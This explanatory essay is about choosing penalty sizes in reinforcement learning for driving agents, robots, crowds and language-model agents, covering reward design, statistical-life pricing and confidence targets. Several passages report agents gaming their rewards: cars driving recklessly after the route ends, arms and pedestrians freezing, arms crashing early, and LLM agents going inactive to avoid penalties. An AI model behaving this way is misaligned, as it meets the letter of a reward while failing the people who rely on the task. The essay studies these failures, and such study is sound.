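A small change made another version pass. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, every run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Because the cars then had no more reward to lose, they drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every moment without a terminal infraction. The bonus is worth up to 60 points and the route up to 40. A car that stays still for the whole run now gets 60. One that crashes halfway through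 both the route and the run gets 0.4 × 49 + 0.6 × 50 = 49.6. The parked car ranks higher, but in the second test p is only about 0.21, so driving ranks higher than parking once the car completes more than about one trip in five.

We can't tell from one planner how common such rewards are today, but Jaeger and colleagues' rebuilt version of Think2Drive, a 2024 driving agent they used for comparison, has a similar reward. The agent earns 1 point for each metre travelled and loses 1 point plus its speed in metres per second for a collision. The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is therefore 11 points, which the agent can earn by driving 11 metres.

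### Can a car learn to drive under a large penalty?

An untrained car crashes constantly, so if the penalty for a collision is large, the car earns less reward early in training by driving than by staying still, and it learns to stay still. It then gains no more driving experience, so it never learns that driving better would earn more reward. Jaeger and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping the penalty small.

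If success is worth 10 and parking 0, a car that crashes on half its trips gains from driving only if the return for a crash is above −10. That limit falls to −990 when the car crashes on one trip in 100, and to −99,990 at one trip in 10,000, which is close to the table's figure for 100,000 km per collision. A penalty small enough to get a beginner driving would therefore be far too lenient once it improved, but starting with a penalty that suits an experienced driver would keep it parked.

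Knox and colleagues accept that the problem exists but reject the conclusion. They argue that the true reward function describes the task, and the task doesn't change just because the car is still bad at it. They propose two ways around the problem. The designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that a large penalty doesn't make parking the better choice. Or the designer can fix the true penalty in advance, train with a smaller one, and raise it step by step to the true value as the car improves. The smaller penalty is then a temporary form of reward shaping, and it stops affecting which policy is best once the penalty reaches its true value.

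This is the better argument about what the penalty should be, but it leaves open whether training with a rising penalty works in practice. Knox and colleagues say that demonstrating this is a task for future research. Jaeger and colleagues' planner doesn't demonstrate it, because its penalty stays at 1 to the end.

### Pricing harm in money

So far, the required distance per collision has come from a judgement about acceptable risk. Knox and colleagues also suggest deriving the penalty directly, by expressing every outcome in money. The return of a trip would be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the trip affects. Because all the amounts share a unit, the designer can add them without inventing weights. For outcomes that nobody buys or sells, the designer would estimate what people would pay to get or avoid them.

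Governments already assign a monetary value to preventing deaths. The value of a statistical life is the amount people would together pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the value is $11.6 million. According to Knox and colleagues, this was the U.S. Department of Transportation's figure for 2020. The department uses such values to assess proposed rules, according to its *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also provides for comparable values for injuries.

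To see what this implies for a car, suppose that one collision in 500 kills someone. The deaths then cost $23,200 per collision on average. If injuries and damage add $26,800, a collision costs $50,000. The indifference point is about 50,000 km per collision when a 10 km trip is worth $10, and about 25,000 km when it is worth $20. Many people would accept more risk to themselves for a more valuable journey, but a pedestrian shares the risk and gets none of the benefit. A sum over everyone involved doesn't account for who gains and who is hurt.

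The official price of a life also varies. The department set it at $2.5 million in 1993 (Gribbin, 2008, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*) and had raised it to $9.6 million for 2015. Some of the rise is inflation. Putnam and Coes (2021), in *Guidance on the Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, write that the department planned to update the figure annually for prices and real incomes, so a designer should use the latest memorandum rather than the 2020 figure. Agencies have also disagreed about how much to value different people's lives. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods in the United States, issued guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew that guidance in February 2026, according to *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, PolicyRisk's summary of the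 official notice.

The figure comes from small risks spread over many people, so it does not justify letting a car run over a particular person in front of it to gain something worth that amount.

Knox and colleagues were surprised at how easily they could put a value on some outcomes, but they found others much harder. The penalties for breaking the law include fines, hours lost in court and time in prison, but these leave out the cost to the police and to other people. Late braking can frighten passengers even when it is safe, and surveys would measure this poorly. Even progress toward the destination is hard to value. A service that always drops its passengers halfway covers the same share of the distance, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, yet Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

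These are good reasons to distrust any particular price, but a designer can't avoid setting one. If a successful trip is worth $10 to its passenger and the reward function gives it 10 points, a return of −50 for a crash already prices the crash at $50.

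## Why does the right penalty differ from one setting to another?

The same penalty can lead a car to drive carefully on one map and recklessly on another, because the penalty's effect depends on what the car must give up to avoid the harm.

### A shortcut and a detour

Suppose a car can take a shortcut, where it collides with probability p, or a safe detour that needs k extra steps. Each step costs s. A collision costs c, and the car can drive on afterwards. The detour lowers the return by ks and the shortcut lowers it by pc on average, so the agent takes the detour only if

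c > ks/p

If each step subtracts 1 from the reward and the shortcut carries a collision risk of 0.1, the collision penalty must exceed 30 to justify a detour that adds three steps, and 80 to justify one that adds eight. With a penalty of 50, the car takes the three-step detour and never collides. On the map with the eight-step detour, it takes the shortcut and collides on one trip in ten.

The penalty needed to justify the detour rises as the shortcut gets safer. If the shortcut's collision risk falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the three-step detour is worth taking only if the penalty exceeds 300. A detour that carries some risk also needs a larger penalty, because only the reduction in risk counts. If the three-step detour lowers the chance of a collision from 0.1 to 0.05, the penalty must exceed 3/0.05 = 60.

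When a collision ends the trip, the car also loses V, the return from the rest of the trip, so the threshold becomes ks/p − V. For the three-step detour, the threshold is 10 if V is 20 and 50 if V is −20, as it may be on a long trip.

### Different harms and different incentives

Whether 50 is the wrong penalty on the second map depends on what the number was for. If a collision really is as bad as 50 steps of delay, the shortcut is the better choice, because it does 5 points of harm on average and the detour does 8. The car's behaviour changes because the circumstances have changed, and the penalty should stay as it is. A designer who is unhappy with the result either thinks a collision is worse than 50 steps of delay or wants a rule that no delay can override.

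In other cases the harm itself is different. Hitting a kerb may scratch a wheel, while hitting a pedestrian may kill them. A collision in a racing game only delays the player by a few seconds. The right penalty also depends on whose interests count. A fleet owner who counts only repair bills will set a smaller penalty than a city that also counts harm to pedestrians. The reward function needs separate entries for such cases, because no single penalty for "a collision" can be right for all of them.

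Designers can penalise the same event differently. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) compares how two driving benchmarks treat running a red light. In CARLA, the penalty is nearly as large as the one for hitting another vehicle. nuPlan does not penalise running the light, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so a car can gain points by driving through.

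If a collision does the same harm on every map, raising the penalty to fix the car's behavior on one map also affects its behavior on others. A penalty of 100 would make the car take the eight-step detour, but it would also make the car take a nine-step detour to avoid the same 10% risk. If the harm of a collision is really 50 points, the nine-step detour wastes four points per trip. A penalty that measures the harm can therefore be used unchanged on a new map, while one that a designer adjusted until the driving looked right is specific to the map, and often to the learning algorithm, used for the adjustment.

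### When no penalty gives the wanted behaviour

Some aims can't be expressed well as a penalty per harmful event. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that rewards are an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to describe a task independently of its environment. They think rewards work best when every outcome can be valued in the same unit, which is hard to do for a scuffed wall.

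In their example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first always puts the agent in a bad state for one step, such as bumping into a table, and then takes it to the goal. The second traps the agent in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise takes it to the goal just as quickly without a bump. The designer wants to maximize the probability of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. That probability is 0 for the first action and 1 − p for the second, so the second is better whenever p is below 1.

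Now let the goal earn 1 and every step in a bad state cost r, with a discount factor of 0.8. The first action returns 0.8 − r. Being stuck forever costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r, so the second action returns

0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

At p = 0.1 the second action's expected return is 0.72 − 0.5r, which beats the first action's 0.8 − r if r is above 0.16. At p = 0.3 it is 0.56 − 1.5r, which is lower than 0.8 − r for every positive r, and a larger penalty widens the gap. The designer cares only whether the agent spends any steps in bad states, but the return counts those steps, and at p = 0.3 the second action averages 1.5 of them after discounting, against 1 for the first.

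Littman and colleagues propose describing the task in a logic instead. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "no bad state until the goal". For the taxi, the statement would be that it eventually picks up the passenger and then eventually makes the delivery. The agent maximises the probability that the statement comes true.

Taken literally, such statements can be impossible to learn. Suppose an agent must stay in a good state forever. One action always keeps it there, while another fails once in a million steps. The first satisfies the statement with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, but no fixed number of trials is sure to distinguish such actions. Littman and colleagues therefore let each requirement expire with a small fixed probability at every step. If it expires after ten steps on average, the second action almost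 always satisfies it, so a small error in the agent's estimates has little effect.

This version, called geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), favours the second action in the slipping example at every slip probability. (The paper names the first action, but that must be a mistake, since the first action always violates the statement.) GLTL succeeds because it remembers whether the agent has already touched a bad state, so the penalty can apply only to the first contact. A reward function could do the same if the designer included that memory in the agent's state.

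The right expiry rate still depends partly on the environment, because every extra step adds a chance that time runs out before the car arrives, which counts as failure. This makes no difference in the slipping example, where both routes to the goal are equally long, but it matters in the detour problem. If the chance is 2% per step, a three-step detour keeps 0.98³, or 94%, of the car's probability of success, compared with 90% on the shortcut. An eight-step detour keeps only 85%. So the car is careful on the first map and takes the shortcut on the second, just as it did with a penalty of 50. An expiry rate of 1% makes it careful on both maps, but it would take the shortcut if the detour were eleven steps or longer.

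### Treating the designed reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes a different approach. It keeps the designer's reward function but treats it as evidence of what the designer wants only in the environment the designer had in mind.

On the map with the three-step detour, every penalty above 30 produces the same driving. If the designer chose 50 for that map and was satisfied, we can infer that the penalty that reflects how bad a collision really is is probably above 30, but not whether it is 50 or 500. On the map with the eight-step detour, the right route depends on that true value, so we can't determine it from the designer's choice of 50.

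The paper's example is a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass. Its designer rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so when the robot meets some, the reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises this function may drive into the lava. Because the training map had no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the designer's choice is no evidence of how bad lava is.

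To turn this into a calculation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a trajectory ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of each terrain, and compute its reward as a weighted sum w·φ(ξ). They assume that a designer whose true weights are w* writes down the weights w̃ with a probability that satisfies

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)])

The expectation is over the trajectories that w̃ produces in the training environment. So designers are more likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour there, and β measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

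To account for this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the trajectory that does best under the worst of them. If one of these weights makes lava disastrous, the robot goes round it. Maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, since that is the same as planning with the average weights.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 measurements per square whose values depended on the terrain. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

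A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of the uncertainty. Their method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is feasible on a small grid but hard in traffic. And it can't find the true reward function if none of the candidates is close to it.

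The zero point of the rewards also matters when an agent plans for the worst case. If the features give one action a value of 0 under every set of weights, the agent will choose it unless the alternative is worth more than 0 under all of them. Shifting all the features by a constant can therefore change the decision, although it would not affect an agent that maximises expected reward.

A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), has the designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines them as evidence of the true reward. For the car, if the designer chose a penalty of 100 on the eight-step map, that would suggest the true penalty is above 80. The paper reports that this approach is easier for designers and gives better results than writing one reward function for all the environments.

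### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

A language model faces a similar choice when it can either answer a question or admit that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer is right with probability q, its expected score is q − c(1 − q), so answering is worthwhile only if

q > c/(1 + c)

This is the indifference point for a car that earns 1 for arriving, loses c for crashing and gets 0 for staying parked. The table shows how the penalty changes the choice of a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

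| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any above 0% | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | abstain |

A guess does little harm in a pub quiz but may do a lot in advice about a drug dose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose to state the standard in the question instead. The instructions would give a confidence target t, tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that, and announce that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. (For a target of 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

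The proposal is mainly about tests. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". That is a penalty of 0, under which a model should always guess. If a test added a penalty without announcing it, the ranking of models would depend on how well each model's caution happened to suit the hidden penalty, and no model could be best in general unless it was always right. With a stated target, one model can adjust to each question, and even an arbitrary target is fair because everyone knows the rule. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a single target is a simplification, since it still treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad.

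It was unclear at first whether a model could learn to follow such a target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, who trained a model with randomly chosen targets and found that its rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. Another group had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to suit every attitude to risk.

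He and colleagues trace the failure to the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong and half abstain, every wrong answer gets a value of −1 and every abstention +1, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The size of the penalty affects these values only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

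They therefore left out the division. That made training unstable, because the penalty at a target of t = 0.9 is nine times the reward for a right answer, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1. To control this, they multiplied all the rewards for a question by a power of (1 − t) and raised the exponent from 0 to 1 during training. This scaling doesn't change the confidence needed to answer, which remains t.

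As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller of the two trained models went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. That is still short of the highest target, 90%. In a separate test on competition mathematics, accuracy generally met the target. But a stated penalty can work only as well as the model can judge its own chance of being right. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger model missed the target by 37 percentage points on average, about as much as a model trained with no penalty for wrong answers. It abstained more often than that model, but most of the answers it gave were still wrong.

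Another option is to train a model to report its confidence and let each application apply its own threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that reported confidence matched accuracy best when the training reward covered a uniform spread of risk thresholds. The model then doesn't need to be given the penalty, but the application needs a rule for turning confidence into a decision.

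### One policy for many penalty weights

Vehicle designers can also tell a policy which reward weights apply. In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated boat that had access to its own reward function. Its strategy could range from giving the planned path priority over almost everything else to giving obstacle avoidance that priority. Its success rate ranged from 84% to 100%, depending on the strategy. The obstacles were circular and stationary.

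Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, applied the idea to city traffic on a much larger scale. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map. One neural network controls them all, so it trains among copies of itself, which is called self-play. Each agent is rewarded for reaching its goals and keeping to its lane, and loses points for collisions, red lights, stop signs and harsh acceleration. The weights of these terms vary between agents, and the network receives each agent's weights as input. Some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. An agent isn't given the others' weights, so it also has to learn to cope with drivers whose behaviour it can't predict.

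If the car in the detour problem had trained this way, with penalties from 10 to 200, it could take the eight-step detour when given a collision penalty of 100 and the shortcut when given 50, without retraining. Similarly, when Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered the weight on red lights, the same network became more likely to run them.

Training covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and took just under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy then beat the best earlier results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of them. In Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. By the researchers' own analysis, only five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

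They also report an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. But the first figure comes from simulated traffic in which every vehicle used the same policy, with weights that put safety first. That is a much easier setting than a real road. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that planners trained by self-play without varied weights hardly ever caused collisions among copies of themselves but did worse among cars that followed a simple driving model. It credits Gigaflow's varied weights with solving this problem well, so the policy may well handle unfamiliar drivers better than those planners did. It has not been tested among human drivers who react to it.

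Later work supports the central claim about driving styles. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of a real city. Changing the weights produced the intended range of behaviour, but the policies scored below Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, partly because there was a loophole at traffic lights and no incentive to stop at stop signs.

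Adjustable weights can also help repair a policy. *CounterPlay* (2026) goes back to a situation before a failure and tries other weights to find a driving style that would have avoided the failure.

The designer still has to decide which weights to use in training. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which adopts Gigaflow's scheme, each agent draws a new set of weights at the start of a run, and the range they are drawn from determines which driving styles the network can learn. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* names two practical drawbacks, the search for a good range and the amount of training. If a car has trained only with collision penalties up to 50, its behaviour at a penalty of 100 would need a separate test.

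## What happens in training when a penalty is too small or too large?

A reward function ranks every possible policy, but a learning algorithm gets information only about the policies it tries. Training can therefore end with a policy other than the top-ranked one, and the size of a penalty affects both which policy ranks first and which one training produces.

Suppose a robot has the same returns as the car in the indifference-point example: 10 for reaching its goal, 0 for standing still and −50 for a collision. At first it collides on 60% of its attempts, and the rate halves with every 100 attempts. Moving has a higher expected return than standing still once the rate is below one in six, which takes 200 attempts. If the penalty is 990 instead of 50, the rate has to fall below one in 100, which takes 600. With either penalty, a skilled policy that moves has the highest expected return.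 But like the untrained car, the robot first learns to stand still, and then moves only when the algorithm makes it try a random action. If that happens in one episode out of 20, the robot needs about 4,000 episodes to make 200 attempts and 12,000 to make 600. Many algorithms also reduce random actions as training goes on, so the robot may never make enough attempts.

A penalty of 5 causes the opposite problem. The robot gets plenty of practice, because moving is the better choice even at a collision rate of 60%. But a careless policy may rank first, and more training can't correct that ranking.

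### Four penalties for a simulated arm

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target with its tip without hitting an obstacle. The target and obstacle were placed randomly, and each episode lasted up to 200 steps. At each step, the arm lost points equal to its distance from the target in metres and gained 2 points if it was within 3 cm. A collision ended the episode and carried a penalty of 20, 100, 200 or 1,000 points. Training lasted 15,000 episodes, and the results are averages over three seeds, which are training runs that differ only in their random events.

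With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It went quickly to the target and sometimes hit the obstacle, which started a new episode. Ten steps at the target were enough to make up for the penalty. Some targets were also out of reach. If a target was 15 cm too far away, waiting until the end of the episode would lose at least 200 × 0.15 = 30 points, so a collision lost fewer points than waiting. With a penalty of 100, a collision lost more.

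Penalties of 100 and 200 brought similar rewards, so the reward curves alone gave little reason to prefer either. But the arm collided half as often during training when the penalty was 200.

With a penalty of 1,000, the arm collided less but stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. This strategy is optimal only for an arm that can't yet move safely, though Pham and colleagues call it the optimal strategy. An arm that spent half an episode at its target would earn nearly 200 points. If we ignore the small penalty for distance, moving scores higher on average than staying put when the arm collides in fewer than one episode in six. With a penalty of 200, the arm only needs to collide in fewer than one episode in two, which it can achieve much earlier in training.

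### Crowds that stand still

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues trained simulated pedestrians to walk through a crowd. Each pedestrian got 10 for reaching its goal, smaller rewards for approaching it, and a penalty for every twelfth-of-a-second step it spent touching another pedestrian or an object. When 12 pedestrians had to cross a circle, they reached their goals most reliably with a penalty near 0.05 per step.

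The pedestrians did worse with both smaller and larger collision penalties. Bumping into people slowed them down, but that wasn't enough to teach them to avoid collisions without a penalty.

In a second test, 50 pedestrians walked through two crossing corridors, with penalties of up to 20. At 20, most of them stood still. Their success rate fell, yet they used less energy than with any other penalty. Energy use was supposed to measure walking efficiency independently of the rewards. By the paper's formula, standing still for 200 steps uses about 37 joules per kilogram of body weight, and walking 20 metres at the most efficient speed about 67. In other versions of the experiment, one group walked efficiently to its goals while the other never moved. Energy use again looked very good, although only half the pedestrians arrived.

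### When a collision ends the episode

Training can also fail when a collision ends the episode. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. In preliminary runs where episodes ended on collision, the collision rate rose to 100% during training unless the reward function also penalised the arm for coming close to a pillar.

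A likely reason is that a beginner lost the fewest points by crashing and ending the run early. In the published reward function, the arm loses 0.05 plus its distance from the goal in metres at each step. An arm that wanders about 20 cm from the goal for all 100 steps loses 25 points, but one that hits a pillar on the third step loses only about 1. Reaching the goal earns a bonus of 5, so a skilled arm that arrives in ten steps does better than either. If the preliminary runs used similar numbers, the arm learned to crash before it learned to reach the goal. For the main experiment, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars and subtracted 0.2 for each step it spent inside one.

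*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of these endings on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot got 10 for reaching its goal, −10 for a collision and a small reward for progress. In the usual setup, the first collision moves the robot to a new start with a new goal. In the alternative, the robot continues from where it is after the first collision, and only a second collision moves it.

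The learning algorithm still treated every collision as the end of the episode, so no later reward could make up for the penalty. During evaluation, any collision counted as a failure. Over ten seeds, the average success rate rose from 93% to 96% on the training map and from 74% to 80% on a new map. The robot also learned faster early on. The rewards were the same in both arrangements, so the improvement came from the extra practice near obstacles, which a reset normally cuts short. The gains were modest, and they were most consistent when only a few collisions were permitted.

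In *SEA-Nav* (2026), collisions rarely end the episode at first, so a four-legged robot can keep exploring. As the robot gets better at reaching goals, collisions end the episode more often, and the program returns the robot to where it was about two seconds before the collision so that it can practise avoiding it.

### Penalties for coming close

Hao also tested whether a larger penalty would keep the arm farther from the pillars. The pillars had a radius of 30 mm in training and up to 55 mm in the tests.

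| Penalty per step | Smallest gap to a 30 mm pillar | Goals reached without a collision, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.9 mm | 8.8% |
| 10 | 17.3 mm | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus a penalty for closeness | 47.9 mm | 89.4% |

Multiplying the penalty by 25 made almost no difference, and multiplying it by 50 helped in only a few of the ten runs. The arm had learned to pass close to the pillars, which was a good policy in training, where every pillar had a radius of 30 mm. The shorter path had a lower step cost, and the collision penalty was the same whether the arm passed 1 mm or 50 mm from a pillar.

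The added penalty starts 8 cm from a pillar and grows as the arm gets closer. It made the paths about 19% longer, but the arm learned faster. Half the runs were free of collisions from 15,000 steps onwards, compared with about 127,500 steps without the penalty. So adding a penalty can speed up learning if the agent receives it when danger is near, before a collision happens.

A collision penalty can speed up learning too, if the action it discourages does not help with the task. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025) penalised a simulated robot hand for touching the piano with anything except its fingertips. Without the penalty, the hand spent much longer pushing its fingers into the piano, which the simulator's soft materials allowed. Both versions played equally well after about two million episodes.

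Even a small collision penalty can change behaviour a good deal when the reward already discourages collisions in other ways. *The One RING* (2024) trained one indoor navigation policy for many robot bodies. Collisions already reduced the reward, because they slowed the robot down and every step carried a penalty. Adding a collision penalty of 0.1 lowered the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03%.

### Why the three penalty sizes can't be compared

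The penalty values in these studies measure different things. A penalty of 20 was too small for Pham and colleagues' arm but made most of the pedestrians stand still, and Hao's penalty started at 0.2.

| Experiment | When the penalty applies | Penalties | Reward for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | once, and the episode ends | 20 to 1,000 | 2 per step at the target, at most 400 |
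| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | at every step of contact | best near 0.05, at most 20 | 10, once |
| Hao | at every step inside a pillar | 0.2, 5 and 10 | 5, once |

For the pedestrians, ten steps of contact at 0.05 each bring a penalty of 0.5, or 5% of the reward for arriving. For Hao's arm, ten steps inside a pillar at 0.2 each bring a penalty of 2, or 40% of its bonus. Pham and colleagues' arm is penalized only once, but it also loses any reward it could have received in the rest of the episode. The tasks, step lengths and learning algorithms differ as well, so a designer can't copy a penalty from one of these experiments into another task.

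### Language-model agents that stop acting

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies penalties for language models that carry out tasks with software. Li works at Pine AI, whose assistant makes phone calls and deals with customer service for its users. The preprint argues that a program can often detect a bad action, such as calling someone outside business hours, more reliably than it can judge progress. The method rewards a completed task and penalises each action that breaks a rule.

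They tested it on TerminalBench, where a model types commands into a real computer system inside a sealed container. The penalty applied to destructive actions, such as deleting a whole directory. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, with and without the penalty, using five seeds for each.

| | Reward for the task only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
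| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The model took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't reduce its violations by doing less. The difference in completed tasks is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two success rates are statistically indistinguishable. But both rates are very low, and a moderate drop in success could easily go undetected in five runs with this much variation. Li and Shi acknowledge that the method still needs testing on a model that can do most of the tasks.

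In a separate experiment, they tested a penalty without any reward for the outcome. A larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The model was penalised for steps that produced an error and got nothing for finishing a proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. The reward function was at fault, because a model that attempts nothing gets 0 and even a perfect prover can't get more, so the reward gives no incentive to learn to prove anything. In the arm with a penalty of 1,000, a better policy did exist.

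Rewarding the outcome corrects the ranking of policies, but training can still go wrong. Many language-model agents learn through GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts all fail, and two break a rule and receive a penalty of 1 each. The average reward across the four is −0.5, so GRPO reinforces the two that broke no rule, even if one of them did nothing. The outcome reward makes no difference until at least one attempt succeeds.

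Li and Shi saw this kind of inaction in a test on airline customer service, where general rules such as "confirm before calling" led an agent to avoid the risky calls altogether. Rules that matched what the task required, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this. But agents trained with these rules did no better on average than agents trained only on the outcome.

The results need independent confirmation, especially since a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the researchers' direction. The models were small by current standards, and people wrote the main rules by hand. Still, the arithmetic predicts the collapse under a penalty alone.

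### Helping a beginner past the penalty

If standing still really has the highest return, the designer has to change the rewards. If a skilled policy would score higher, the problem is getting the agent to learn it, and several methods can help.

**Starting with a competent policy** was one of Knox and colleagues' two proposals for driving. If the robot in the first example starts with a collision rate of 0.5%, moving is the better choice from the first episode, even with a penalty of 990. In an extreme example from Li and Shi, an agent had to read an access file and request permission before it could change a protected file. The untrained model never did this, so it could not be rewarded for doing so, and every method based on rewards alone failed. One demonstration was enough for the agent to learn the task and succeed on new versions of it. But the designer needs a source of good behaviour,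 which may be hard to find for a new task.

Knox and colleagues' other proposal is to raise the penalty gradually. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used this approach earlier. It first trains the agent near a route known to reach the goal, with no collision penalty, and then raises the penalty step by step. The difficulty is that the critic, the network that estimates future reward, has to keep relearning its estimates. If a situation leads to a collision 20% of the time, raising the penalty from 20 to 50 lowers its value by 6, although nothing in the environment has changed.

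The penalty also shouldn't rise faster than the agent improves. If the robot still collides on 5% of its attempts, raising the penalty from 50 to 990 makes standing still the better choice again. A designer can tie the increases to the measured collision rate, or use an algorithm that adjusts the penalty to keep collisions within a set limit.

Li and Shi do the opposite and phase out their penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules. In their tests, keeping them led to needlessly long episodes. Phasing them out makes sense for signals that only help the agent learn. But if a penalty stands for real harm, a harmful policy can rank first again once the penalty is removed, and further training may then undo the good behaviour.

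A penalty at each time step makes waiting less attractive. Meyer and colleagues added one for a simulated boat that could otherwise get a reward of 0 by stopping in a safe place away from its path. They chose the penalty's size so that a boat on the path, with no obstacles nearby, would get a net reward of 0 at a tenth of its top speed.

As in the 100-step example, the side effect is that crashing can become the better choice. The boat's penalties for each step and for a collision both depend on λ, the weight given to following the path. At λ = 0.5, a boat that stops far from the path and from any obstacle loses 0.6 per step, or at most 600 in total with the discount factor of 0.999. A collision loses 1,000, so stopping is better than crashing. At λ = 0.9, stopping loses up to 1,080 and a collision only 200, so a boat that hasn't learned to follow the path would do better by crashing.

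A designer can also penalise low speed. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) used trial and error to set the weight on keeping to the desired speed at 0.5 and the weight on collisions at 20. They warn that if the speed weight is too small, the car may drive very slowly or not at all. For language-model agents, a penalty on each step slowed learning in one of Li and Shi's tests. They also advise against penalising a mere lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking none.

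**Rewarding the right action as well as penalising the wrong one can help.** An agent penalised for changing a file without reading it first can avoid the penalty by reading the file before changing it, or by leaving it alone. A credit for reading favours the first option. In the proof experiment, with a credit added to the penalty, one run reached full success but the other two still collapsed. On simpler office tasks, Li and Shi's agents consistently combined high success with few violations only when training included the credits, some demonstrations and the gradual phasing-out.

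Credits can also create loopholes. In the Rust version of the taxi, a credit for every legal pick-up would reward the taxi for putting its passenger out and picking them up again. Li and Shi limit this by giving the credit only when the agent meets a requirement that is still outstanding. The taxi would then earn one credit per passenger, no matter how many times it picked that passenger up.

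## Can a limit on harm replace a penalty weight?

In the examples so far, the designer chose the size of a penalty and found out after training how much harm the agent did. The designer can instead set a limit on harm and let the training algorithm find a penalty that keeps the agent within it.

The standard formulation comes from Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the cost measures only harm. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

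maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

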